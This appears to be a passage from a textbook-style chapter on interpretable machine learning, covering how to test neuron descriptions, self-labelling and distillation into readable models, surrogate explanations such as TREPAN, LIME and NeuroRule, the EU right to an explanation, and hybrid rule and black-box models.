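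A judge that uses a neuron's name to predict which passages fire it can be right 95 percent of the time and still be wrong about most of the passages it picks. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the passages that fire it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick 95 of the 100 that fire the neuron, but it will also pick 4,995 of the 99,900 that don't, so fewer than 2 percent of its picks will be right. Random passages also make the task easy. The name "places in America" might do nearly as well as "Colorado" if hardly any of the random passages mention America. A stricter test would include near misses, such as passages about Utah.

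Tigges and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that the judge had estimated from the description, token by token. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage, though only for strong activations. In the second, the agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would rarely allow that, so this is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most strongly.

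The choice of test passages matters too. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that safety researchers wanted to understand networks largely because of what models might do in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in those situations. For example, the neuron that Tigges and colleagues associate with Colorado also has a rare second role to do with tornadoes, which a test on ordinary passages could easily miss. Units that had looked 96 percent accurate on normal photographs showed the same weakness on the altered birds.

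### What should happen when someone changes the part

A unit's activation can correlate perfectly with rain even if the rest of the model does not use that unit. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat correlation with a property as only the first of three conditions for saying that activations represent that property.

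The next step is to test the name by changing the part. If "rain" is the right name for a neuron's role in the model, increasing the neuron's activation should make words like "umbrella" more likely and leave unrelated predictions mostly unchanged. The "high grade" unit in the biopsy example fails this test because setting it to 1 also changes the model's assumptions about the spread of the cancer. The John neuron would fail under any name that described only hackers and evangelists.

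Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to steer models. This worked about as well as methods that need training. The same kind of neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So the names were good enough to find useful neurons, but those neurons didn't cover everything people mean by "harmful".

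The name on a part may still be right even if switching that part off changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network make up for the missing one. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Turning a part up avoids some of this problem, and switching off a whole group of parts with related names avoids more.

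### Whether a random network would earn the same names

The dead salmon in that title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a real one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

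Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, also did better than it should have.

*SAEBench* (2025) found the same problem with named features. It compared sparse autoencoders trained on a working language model with others trained on a random version of it. Automatic scores for how well the features could be described were only slightly higher for the working model. Probes reached 94 percent accuracy on the working model and 84 percent on the random one, which would have seemed high without the comparison.

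Text is full of regularities, and a random network probably preserves many of them. If one of its units happens to fire on the word "rain", the name "rain" will predict the unit's activation very well. The name is true, but it describes the text and not anything the network has learned to do.

The evidence for a name has to be stronger than what the same method finds in a control. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the method on the same network with random weights. In their own trial with probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. A second control is a random combination of neurons from the trained network. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than such combinations, so a convincing set of example pictures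 for one neuron proved very little.

If a naming method scores 70 on a trained network and 65 on a random one, only the five-point difference can count as evidence about what training produced. Méloux and colleagues call even this comparison "a very low bar", since a name can score higher on the trained network than on a random one and still be wrong about what the part does.

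## Readable models trained on a black box's labels

A readable model trained on a black box's class labels, as in a self-labelling grey box, can contain a false pattern even if its parts are named accurately.

### How self-labelling works

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old applications but knows the outcome of only 100. A decision tree trained on 100 cases would probably be poor, so the lender does this:

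1. Train a black box, the teacher, on the 100 applications with known outcomes.
2. Use the teacher to predict "repay" or "default" for the other 900.
3. Train a readable model, the student, on all 1,000 applications, treating the teacher's predictions as if they were outcomes.
4. Use only the student to classify new applicants.

This works if the extra cases help the student more than the teacher's mistakes harm it. If the teacher mislabels 12 percent of the 900, then 108 of the student's 1,000 training labels are wrong, or 10.8 percent. The lender could instead keep only the 500 labels with the highest confidence. If 4 percent of those are wrong, the student has 20 wrong labels among 600, or 3.3 percent. But the student then has fewer cases to learn from, and the missing ones are the borderline applicants, who would help it set its thresholds.

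*An Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Using Two Different Strategies for Amended Self-Labeling* (Grau, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps every machine label but gives the doubtful ones less weight. It tests two ways of doing this. The first uses the teacher's probability as the weight, so a label with a probability of 60 percent counts as 0.6 of a case. If the average probability is 0.9 for the correct labels and 0.65 for the wrong ones, the wrong labels' share of the total weight falls from 10.8 to 8 percent. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 60 percent of the labels with a probability of 60 percent are correct.

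The second way compares each case with nearly identical ones. A label gets a high weight if those cases consistently have the same label, and a low weight if they mostly have a different one. This method comes from rough set theory, which deals with inconsistent data, and it doesn't need probabilities. It also applies to the true labels, so it can reduce the influence of an outcome a clerk mistyped.

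Pintelas and colleagues train the teacher in rounds. In each round, the program adds only the machine labels whose probability exceeds a threshold, then retrains the teacher on the enlarged data. The student learns from the final dataset. They argue that labelling every case, as an earlier version of Grau's method did, introduces mistakes that could make the student worse.

Grau and colleagues reply that they had already proposed in 2018 to use the teacher's confidence, and that weighting the labels makes the rounds largely unnecessary. Retraining in rounds is also risky, because the teacher may become more confident in its own mistakes when it trains on them. A threshold removes low-confidence labels but can't remove mistakes that the teacher makes with high confidence.

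### Two sets of experiments

Grau and colleagues used 55 datasets with between about 100 and 19,000 cases. They hid most of the labels, leaving 10 to 40 percent of the training cases labelled. For a dataset of 106 people with suspected appendicitis, 10 percent meant about 11 people. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

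A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time when chance alone would give 60 percent has a kappa of 0.5.

The choice of teacher mattered most. With 10 percent of the cases labelled, the students of a random forest had an average kappa of 0.55 or 0.56, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 for students of a neural network or a support vector machine. It made almost no difference whether the student was a C4.5 tree, a RIPPER rule list or a list from PART, which repeatedly grows part of a tree and turns its best leaf into a rule.

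Weighting the labels rarely changed kappa much, but it made the students smaller. The table compares the number of rules PART learned from all the labels with the number it learned from the true labels alone.

| How the labels were weighted | Rules, 10% labelled | Rules, 40% labelled | Kappa, 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.1 times as many | 1.6 times as many | 0.56 and 0.62 |
| By the teacher's probability | 2.1 times as many | 1.3 times as many | 0.56 and 0.62 |
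| By agreement with similar cases | 2.0 times as many | about the same | 0.56 and 0.62 |

Self-labelling therefore at least doubled the number of rules when true labels were scarce, even with weighting. Grau and colleagues also warn that weighting makes the student's rules mainly explain the cases with the most reliable labels. A lender would often be more interested in the cases with doubtful labels.

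They then compared their best student with four leading self-labelling methods, which they consider too complex to be transparent. With 10 percent of cases labelled, the student's kappa was 0.56 and the others' were between 0.48 and 0.51. With 40 percent labelled, the student still led, with 0.62 against 0.56 to 0.60, but the lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant against every one of the four. None of the four was a random forest trained on the labelled cases alone, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a lender gives up by using the student instead of its teacher. In a separate test, adding unlabelled cases improved the student's accuracy, most clearly when it had few true labels.

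Pintelas and colleagues used six datasets, with 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of the cases labelled. Their readable baseline was a model that had labelled the extra cases itself, so the first comparison in the table shows the benefit of a better teacher but not of using unlabelled cases at all.

| Dataset | Cases | Student compared with the self-taught readable model | Student compared with the black box |
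|---|---|---|---|
| School grades, one semester | 2,260 | better | clearly worse |
| School grades, two semesters | 2,260 | better | clearly worse |
| Australian credit cards | 690 | better | better |
| Bank marketing | 4,119 | better in most cases | similar |
| Breast cancer, Coimbra | 116 | almost the same | similar |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 569 | mostly better, but worse in two settings | similar |

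The student outperformed the readable model mostly when 10 to 30 percent of the cases were labelled. With 40 or 50 percent labelled, the two usually performed about equally well. On the Wisconsin data, the student did worse in two settings, at 40 and 50 percent, both with a single randomised tree as the readable model.

Pintelas and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to small datasets, because a black box trained on too few true labels mislabels many of the remaining examples. That fits the Coimbra data, where 10 percent of the data was only about ten people. It fits the Wisconsin data less well, because the readable model trained on the black box's labels did worse only when true labels were most plentiful. A likelier reason there is that the black box's labels could add little to a readable model that already had 200 or more true ones.

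They illustrate the student with a tree for the Coimbra data, which cover 64 people with breast cancer and 52 without. A support vector machine was the teacher. One patient was 51 years old, with a blood glucose of 103 and a score of 0.70 on HOMA, an index of insulin resistance. The tree classifies this person as follows:

1. Is the person 37 or younger? No.
2. Is HOMA 2.36 or lower? Yes.
3. Is glucose 91.5 or lower? No, so predict "patient".

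The prediction is correct, and anyone can check how the tree reached it. Pintelas and colleagues turn the path into a general rule that people over 37 with low HOMA and glucose above 91.5 are "most probably" patients. The rule is much less certain than the prediction, because some of the labels behind its thresholds came from the support vector machine. More than half of the people in the data also had cancer, so the rule would be wrong about most people in the general population who meet its conditions.

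### Why a teacher can help

A model can learn more from a black box's guesses than from true labels alone. One reason is that trees need a lot of data. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) points out that each node in the lower part of a tree receives only a small fraction of the training cases. If a balanced tree starts with 1,024 cases, only eight are left at each node after seven questions. The black box can label additional cases to fill those nodes.

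A teacher's scores can also give the student more information about each case than the true labels do. Training the student on these scores is called mimic learning, or distillation. Two borrowers who both repaid have the same true label, but the teacher might give one a 98 percent chance of repaying and the other 55 percent, which marks the second as a borderline case.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) got the best results by training on the teacher's raw scores, before they were converted to probabilities. Raw scores make differences between confident predictions easier to learn. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

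Some true labels are also the result of luck. A reliable borrower may default after losing a job, and a tree may build a branch around that one case. A teacher that has learned from many similar borrowers will probably still predict "repay", so a student trained on its predictions isn't exposed to the fluke. Pintelas and colleagues suggest this is one reason mimic learning works. But if a real pattern is rare, the teacher can smooth it over in the same way, and the student then can't learn it.

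Finally, a small model may be able to represent a good solution that its training program can't find from the true labels. Ba and Caruana trained a shallow neural network with about 12 million weights to recognise speech sounds. It got 23.1 percent wrong when it learned from true labels and 21.6 percent when it learned from the scores of a group of deeper networks. The shallow network was therefore capable of matching a deeper network of the same size, which got 21.9 percent wrong when trained on true labels.

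Neither network is readable. A teacher also doesn't solve every search problem. In the example of the 40 borrowers with salaries and seasonal incomes, a perfect teacher would give them the labels they already have, so the greedy program would still start with home-ownership.

Two studies tried mimic learning with trees. Frosst and Hinton used "soft" trees with eight or nine levels, in which each node weighs all the inputs together. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) used records of 398 patients in a children's hospital, 80 of whom died within 60 days. The study had no additional unlabelled patients, so any improvement came from learning from the black box's scores.

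| Student and task | Trained on true labels | Trained with a teacher | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, handwritten digits (accuracy) | 94.5% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Soft tree, printed letters (accuracy) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Single tree, deaths (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Boosted trees, deaths (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.73–0.77 |

Every student model improved, but only the boosted trees performed as well as the neural networks. Che and colleagues call boosted trees interpretable, although their model adds up the outputs of as many as 100 trees with up to eight leaves each, which is too many for a person to follow.

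The single tree's improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Che and colleagues let their trees grow until every leaf was pure, so a tree trained on true labels was likely to overfit, and pruning might have improved it without a teacher. Logistic regression trained on true labels had an AUC of 0.69, about the same as the tree with a teacher. On a second task, predicting which patients would do well after time on a ventilator, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.76, while the trees with a teacher had 0.68 to 0.71. A hospital that wanted a readable model would have done at least as well using logistic regression without distillation.

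### Tabular foundation models as teachers

Tabular foundation models are obvious teachers because they predict so well. However, they predict from a table of past cases, so if a lender asks about a borrower already in that table, the network can use the borrower's own outcome. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) reports that labels made this way are useless for teaching. The solution is to divide the records into, say, five parts and label each part using only the other four.

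The study and *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) both used boosted trees and neural networks as students. In the second study, one type of boosted-tree model kept 98.8 to 99.6 percent of the teacher's AUC on 16 two-class datasets. These students are much faster than their teachers, but they aren't readable.

*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a linear model with few weights as its readable student. A single linear model can't follow a complicated pattern, so the method fits a new one for each case, using both similar past cases and the black-box teacher's prediction. The teacher's prediction counts more if the teacher is more accurate overall than the linear student, or if there are few similar cases. A loan applicant can see which inputs mattered for their own prediction, but the next applicant gets different weights, so the lender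 has no single model to inspect.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, don't use the teacher's labels at all. Their method, TabDistill, uses the teacher only to decide which inputs an additive model should combine:

1. Give the training data to a foundation model.
2. For each case, mask different groups of inputs and record how the prediction changes, to find inputs that matter jointly.
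3. Count which combinations come up most often across the cases, and keep the top few.
4. Train an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on the true labels, with a term for each of these combinations.

On a dataset of used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found that longitude, latitude and model type jointly affected the price. The EBM's usual search covers only pairs of features, so it would miss this three-way interaction.

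Jia and colleagues tested the method on 79 small datasets, 44 of them for classification, and ranked nine ways of choosing combinations. With one combination allowed, TabDistill's average rank by F1 was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the EBM's usual search and 4.4 for RuleFit's rules. By AUC, the usual search ranked slightly better than TabDistill when five or six combinations were allowed. Average ranks don't show how large the improvements were. In a comparison on datasets for predicting numbers, the foundation model still ranked ahead of the EBM built using it.

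*Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model to suggest rules. For hepatitis patients, one possible rule is that those who take antiviral drugs and feel generally unwell will survive. The program keeps this rule as a candidate if the model estimates that such patients have at least an 80 percent chance of survival. CORELS or an older rule learner called CBA then builds a classifier from the candidates using the true outcomes. On five small medical datasets, these classifiers averaged 84.5 percent accuracy, compared with 83.5 percent when the candidates came from the best conventional method. On five larger datasets, the averages were 86.5 percent and 88.1 percent.

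These last two methods are safer than self-labelling in one respect. Jia and colleagues warn that the teacher may pass on spurious combinations, but the EBM is fitted to the true labels, so a combination with no real effect should end up with a nearly flat term. Self-labelling lacks this protection because the student is trained on the teacher's mistakes as if they were real outcomes.

### Whether the student's rules are true

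The student's rules describe its own predictions exactly, but the pattern in them may be the teacher's error. The harm these errors do depends on where they fall. If the 108 wrong labels in the lender's data are scattered at random, most leaves of the student's tree will still have a majority of correct labels, and the student may even be more accurate than its teacher. If the wrong labels all fall on one group, the student will learn a rule that reproduces them.

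Suppose the 100 applications with known outcomes include only five from farmers, four of whom defaulted. The teacher then labels all 150 farmers among the other 900 applicants "default", although 108 of them repaid. It labels everyone else correctly, so its error rate is still 12 percent. The student now has 155 farmers to learn from, 154 of them labeled "default", and it learns the rule "if the applicant is a farmer, predict default".

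The lender can read this rule and see exactly how the student will classify farmers. But the rule appears to be based on 155 cases when it is based on only five, and 72 percent of the other 150 farmers repaid. A tree trained on the true labels alone might have learned the same rule, but anyone checking it would have seen how little evidence supported it. Keeping only high-confidence labels wouldn't help if the teacher's labels for farmers were among them.

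Testing the student on the teacher's labels can't reveal the problem. Suppose the lender takes another 300 applications, 50 of them from farmers, and has the same teacher label them. The student agrees with the teacher every time and scores 100 percent. If 36 of the 50 farmers actually repaid, its real accuracy is 88 percent. The 100 percent measures only the student's fidelity, which is how well it imitates the teacher. Fidelity is sometimes the right thing to measure. In one test, Jia and colleagues replaced the true labels with a decision tree's predictions to see how well other models could recover the tree.

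To measure the student's accuracy, the lender needs true labels that neither the teacher nor the student has used. It can also use these labels to test a tree trained on true labels alone, which shows whether self-labelling helped. The lender can check individual rules too. If it found out whether 30 randomly chosen farmers from the 150 had repaid, it would expect about 22 to have done so, more than enough to reject the rule.

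Testing is difficult because lenders and hospitals use self-labelling when they have few true labels. If the lender sets aside 50 of its 100 true labels for testing, the teacher has only 50 to learn from, and a measured accuracy of 85 percent could easily be off by ten points. Rotating which cases are used for testing makes better use of the labels but doesn't create more of them. Grau and Pintelas avoided this problem because they had hidden the labels themselves and could test on cases whose true labels they knew.

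They also hid the labels at random, so the labelled cases resembled the unlabelled ones. In practice, labels are often missing for a reason. A lender mostly lacks outcomes for the applicants it turned down, who may differ from those it accepted. A test on accepted applicants can't show whether the teacher's labels for the others are correct. To check those labels, the lender would have to grant some of the loans it would otherwise refuse and record whether they were repaid.

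## Rules that stand beside a working black box

A lender whose black box makes fewer mistakes than any readable model may decide to keep the black box and explain its decisions. One way is to fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the black box's outputs. Like a student model, a surrogate is trained on the black box's labels, but it doesn't replace the black box. The applicant receives the black box's decision and an explanation drawn from the surrogate.

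### Imitating the black box everywhere

A global surrogate tries to match the black box on every case. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, grows a decision tree that imitates a neural network:

1. Have the network label the training cases, and ignore the true outcomes.
2. Find the branch where another question would most improve the tree's agreement with the network.
3. If few training cases reach that branch, invent more that resemble them, and have the network label those too.
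4. Add the question that best separates the network's labels, and repeat until the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 keeps the lower branches from running short of data.

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate agrees with the black box. It limits how far apart their error rates can be, because two models that give the same label are either both right or both wrong. Only the disagreements can make a difference:

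difference between the two error rates ≤ 1 − fidelity

Suppose the black box is wrong about 120 of 1,000 applicants, and the surrogate agrees with it on 900. If the black box is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements and the surrogate in the other 40, the surrogate makes 120 − 40 + 60 = 140 mistakes. Depending on how often it is right when the two disagree, the surrogate could make anywhere from 20 to 220 mistakes.

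This guarantee covers only the overall rate of agreement. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are farmers, a surrogate with 90 percent fidelity could disagree with the black box on every farmer.

At 90 percent fidelity, the surrogate gives 100 of the 1,000 applicants a reason for an outcome they did not receive. For example, it may explain why someone will repay when the black box has refused them. The lender can at least find these cases by comparing the surrogate's labels with the black box's, and send those applicants no reason.

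The other 900 are harder to check, because two models can agree without using the same inputs. Suppose the black box refuses everyone with an income of $40,000 or less and accepts everyone else. If 90 percent of the people it refuses rent their homes and 90 percent of those it accepts own theirs, the rule "refuse tenants" has a fidelity of 90 percent. But the black box doesn't use housing, so it would still refuse a low-income tenant who bought a home. To test the rule, the lender can change "tenant" to "owner" in some applications and run them through the black box again. If the decisions never change, housing isn't the reason for them.

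### Imitating the black box around one case

LIME, a method from 2016, imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain one refusal, it works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, each with a slightly different income, number of missed payments and so on.
2. Get the black box's prediction for each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
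4. Fit a linear model with a few inputs to these predictions, and report its weights as the explanation.

A complicated model may behave simply around one applicant, so a local surrogate can have high fidelity even when no short global one does. But the explanation can depend on the size of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. For example, the black box with the $40,000 cut-off refuses an applicant who earns $35,000. If the copies have incomes between $33,000 and $37,000, the black box refuses them all, and LIME gives income no weight. If their incomes are spread evenly from $25,000 to $45,000, the black box accepts a quarter of the copies, and income looks decisive.

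*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) notes that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same case. Unlike a sufficient reason, a LIME weight guarantees nothing about the label. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* also cites several demonstrations that people with bad intentions can make such explanations misleading.

### Rules evolved to match a network

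Kodavanti and colleagues argue that a doctor needs one lasting set of rules for all patients rather than a new explanation for each, so their program, NeuroRule, produces a global surrogate. It begins with a trained neural network and a population of 100 rule sets. In each of 200 generations, it scores the rule sets by their agreement with the network, then combines and mutates the better ones. A second version also gives higher scores to rule sets with fewer conditions. When several rules apply to a patient, the program adds their weights for each class and chooses the class with the highest total.

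The researchers used three medical datasets. They trained the network on patients whose measurements were in the middle of the range and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. These are the results for the version that rewards brevity, with the middle 80 percent of the data counted as typical:

| Test patients | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
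| Breast cancer, typical | 100.0% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 75.9% | 92.5% | 16.6% |
| Heart disease, typical | 88.8% | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.1% |
| Diabetes, typical | 74.9% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.2% | 69.8% | 0.6% |

The rule sets were very short, averaging 1.5 conditions for breast cancer, 7 for heart disease and 5.8 for diabetes. Without the reward for brevity, the averages were between 39 and 132.

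The last column follows from the limit on the difference between error rates. Kodavanti and colleagues trained the rules for fidelity but report their accuracy instead, so we can calculate only the minimum disagreement between the network and the rules. The actual disagreement could be much larger. For example, they could disagree about as many as 52.7 percent of typical diabetes patients without changing either accuracy figure.

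The rules' higher accuracy on extreme patients makes them a worse description of the network, although the researchers count it as a strength and it would be one if the rules replaced the network. To be 16.6 points more accurate than the network on extreme breast cancer cases, the rules had to disagree with it on at least 16.6 percent of those cases. The advantage also depended on how the researchers split the data. When they trained the network on the middle 95 percent, it classified 98.7 percent of the remaining breast cancer cases correctly, compared with 93.0 percent for the rules.

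Imitating the network may not be worthwhile if true labels are available. Rules that imitated the network were more accurate than rules evolved from the true diagnoses in 15 of 18 comparisons without the reward for brevity, but in only 8 of 18 with it. Perhaps imitating the network and rewarding brevity both protect against overfitting, so using both adds little to using one.

An outside inspector may be able to query a network without having its training data. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by inventing patients with random values within each input's range and having the network label them. Rules learned from these invented patients were 0.7 to 7.5 points less accurate on typical patients than rules learned from the original patients. The researchers suggest that the network was unreliable for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, and that the rules reproduced its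 mistakes.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations and so can't trust the black box either. She also argues that if a surrogate always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. A global surrogate with 98 percent fidelity disagrees with the black box on two cases in a hundred, so it makes at most two more mistakes per hundred cases. A lender that has such a surrogate should consider using it for the decisions. This doesn't apply to LIME, because its many local models don't combine into one short model.

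Rudin's main example of a surrogate with the wrong inputs is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. If so, ProPublica's model may depend on race only because straight lines fit the effects of age and criminal history poorly. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

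A surrogate can also hide what a decision-maker needs to know. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to take it into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out, which they could see in a transparent model. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all records contain an error. A judge given a surrogate with three inputs has little chance of noticing such an error.

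One reply is that even an imperfect surrogate can help find faults. Suppose the pneumonia team had fitted a tree to its neural networks, and the tree had predicted a lower risk for asthmatics. The team could have checked whether the networks did the same by running the same patients through them with and without asthma. Ruling out a false lead would have taken only a few queries. But a surrogate that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the black box is sound. Rudin also objects that the team would now have two models to troubleshoot.

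Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, distinguish explaining a working black box from explaining a model to learn about the world. For the second purpose, people can skip the black box and fit a readable model to the data. They compared decision trees with rules extracted from black boxes on six small datasets. The trees did better on three, slightly worse on two and considerably worse on the sixth, which records who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The comparison favoured extraction because it used only each extraction method's best result across the black boxes.

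*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that surrogates don't reproduce a black box's reasoning. It argues that an approximation can still help doctors understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Knowing roughly when a system predicts high risk seems useful for working with it. Justification is more doubtful, since a doctor who repeats a reason the system never used hasn't justified the decision.

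The philosopher Alex John London defends black boxes in medicine by arguing that tested accuracy matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is very incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring benefits that make up for their extra mistakes. He would limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and compare it with standard care in trials.

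On this view, the model that rated asthmatics as low risk was correct about patients who receive the usual care. The mistake would have been using it to decide who gets that care. London adds that a readable model can encourage this mistake, because people take its associations for causes. He is right about where the error lay, but the Pittsburgh team found it by reading a rule, and a trial could have revealed it only by sending some asthmatics home.

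London's argument is strongest when the black box is more accurate, which it often isn't on tables of medical or financial records. The argument also gives little support for using surrogates, because he thinks a well-tested black box doesn't need one. A review that Blackman co-wrote finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

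### What an applicant is owed

Good test results don't help an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. The Court of Justice set out what this right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. Her explanation therefore supported the opposite decision to the one she received, as a surrogate's explanation does when the surrogate and the black box disagree about an applicant.

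The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the agency from it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

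The judgment doesn't discuss surrogates, but "actually applied" is a difficult standard for them to meet. The rule "refuse tenants" would fail because the black box applied no such principle. The lender would do better to vary the applicant's income in the black box's input until the label changes, then tell the applicant that they would have been accepted with an income of $41,000. That statement is true of the black box and doesn't require a surrogate. However, such a statement is harder to find when the label changes only if several inputs change together, and it doesn't tell the applicant every factor that affected the decision.

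A readable model can also fail the standard. A lender that sent every applicant a list of 200 rules would be describing all the steps, which the Court considers insufficient.

### Rules for the easy cases

A hybrid model avoids the problem of fidelity by letting the rules make some of the decisions. The lender might use this one:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments last year, predict "default".
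2. Otherwise, if income is above $100,000, predict "repay".
3. Otherwise, use the neural network's prediction.

When one of the first two lines decides an applicant's case, the applicant gets a reason that comes from the decision itself. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* calls the share of all cases decided by the rules the model's transparency. Its method, HybridCORELS, adapts the exact search of CORELS and lets the user set a minimum transparency. It minimises the same quantity as CORELS plus a penalty on the share of cases left to the black box, which is so small that it only breaks ties. Older methods had no fixed minimum, so two runs with the same settings could leave very different shares to the black box.

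The lender can train the two parts in either order. If it trains the black box first, the program can then choose rules that correct some of that model's mistakes. If it learns the rules first, it can train the black box to focus on the remaining cases. In one experiment, this raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.3 points.

On two sets of US census records, the rules could decide about 70 percent of cases while the whole system stayed as accurate as the black box alone. These four hybrids predict whether people in Texas have a job:

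| Method | Rules | Share they decide | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Older method, rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The researchers picked these examples by their test scores, so the accuracies are slightly too high. If the rules decide still more cases, accuracy eventually falls.

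On the COMPAS records, a hybrid of three rules and a random forest did better than the forest alone. One rule predicted no further crime for people aged 30 or over with no prior offences. The rules decided 42.7 percent of cases, the forest decided the rest, and the hybrid was 68.1 percent accurate. The rules may have reduced overfitting. But Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS itself, so a court may not need the forest.

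Readable rules also expose things a lender should know. Three of the four employment models have a rule that predicts that older women don't work. A lender could see a rule like this and remove it, but the black box might use sex in the same way for the remaining cases.

People whose cases go to the black box still get no explanation, and these tend to be the difficult cases, where an explanation would matter most. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* suggests that a committee of experts could check the black box's decisions. If the rules decide 70 percent of 1,000 applications, the committee has only 300 to check.

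### A readable last step

Another kind of partly transparent model uses a black box for every case but makes the last step readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, adapt TabICL, a tabular foundation model. TabICL converts each record into a list of 512 numbers, and a small neural network turns an applicant's list into a prediction. The adapted version, KernelICL, replaces that final network with a weighted average:

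chance of repayment = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a past borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. The weights add up to 1. In the versions that measure distance, they are larger for borrowers whose 512 numbers are closer to the applicant's. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third defaulted, the predicted chance of repayment is 80 percent. The lender can see how much each past borrower counted. Unlike a surrogate's weights, these weights produced the prediction.

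This change barely lowers accuracy. On 55 two-class datasets, the best version of KernelICL averaged 82.88 percent. TabICL scored 83.05 percent on its own and 83.33 percent when it averaged many predictions, and neither difference from KernelICL was statistically significant.

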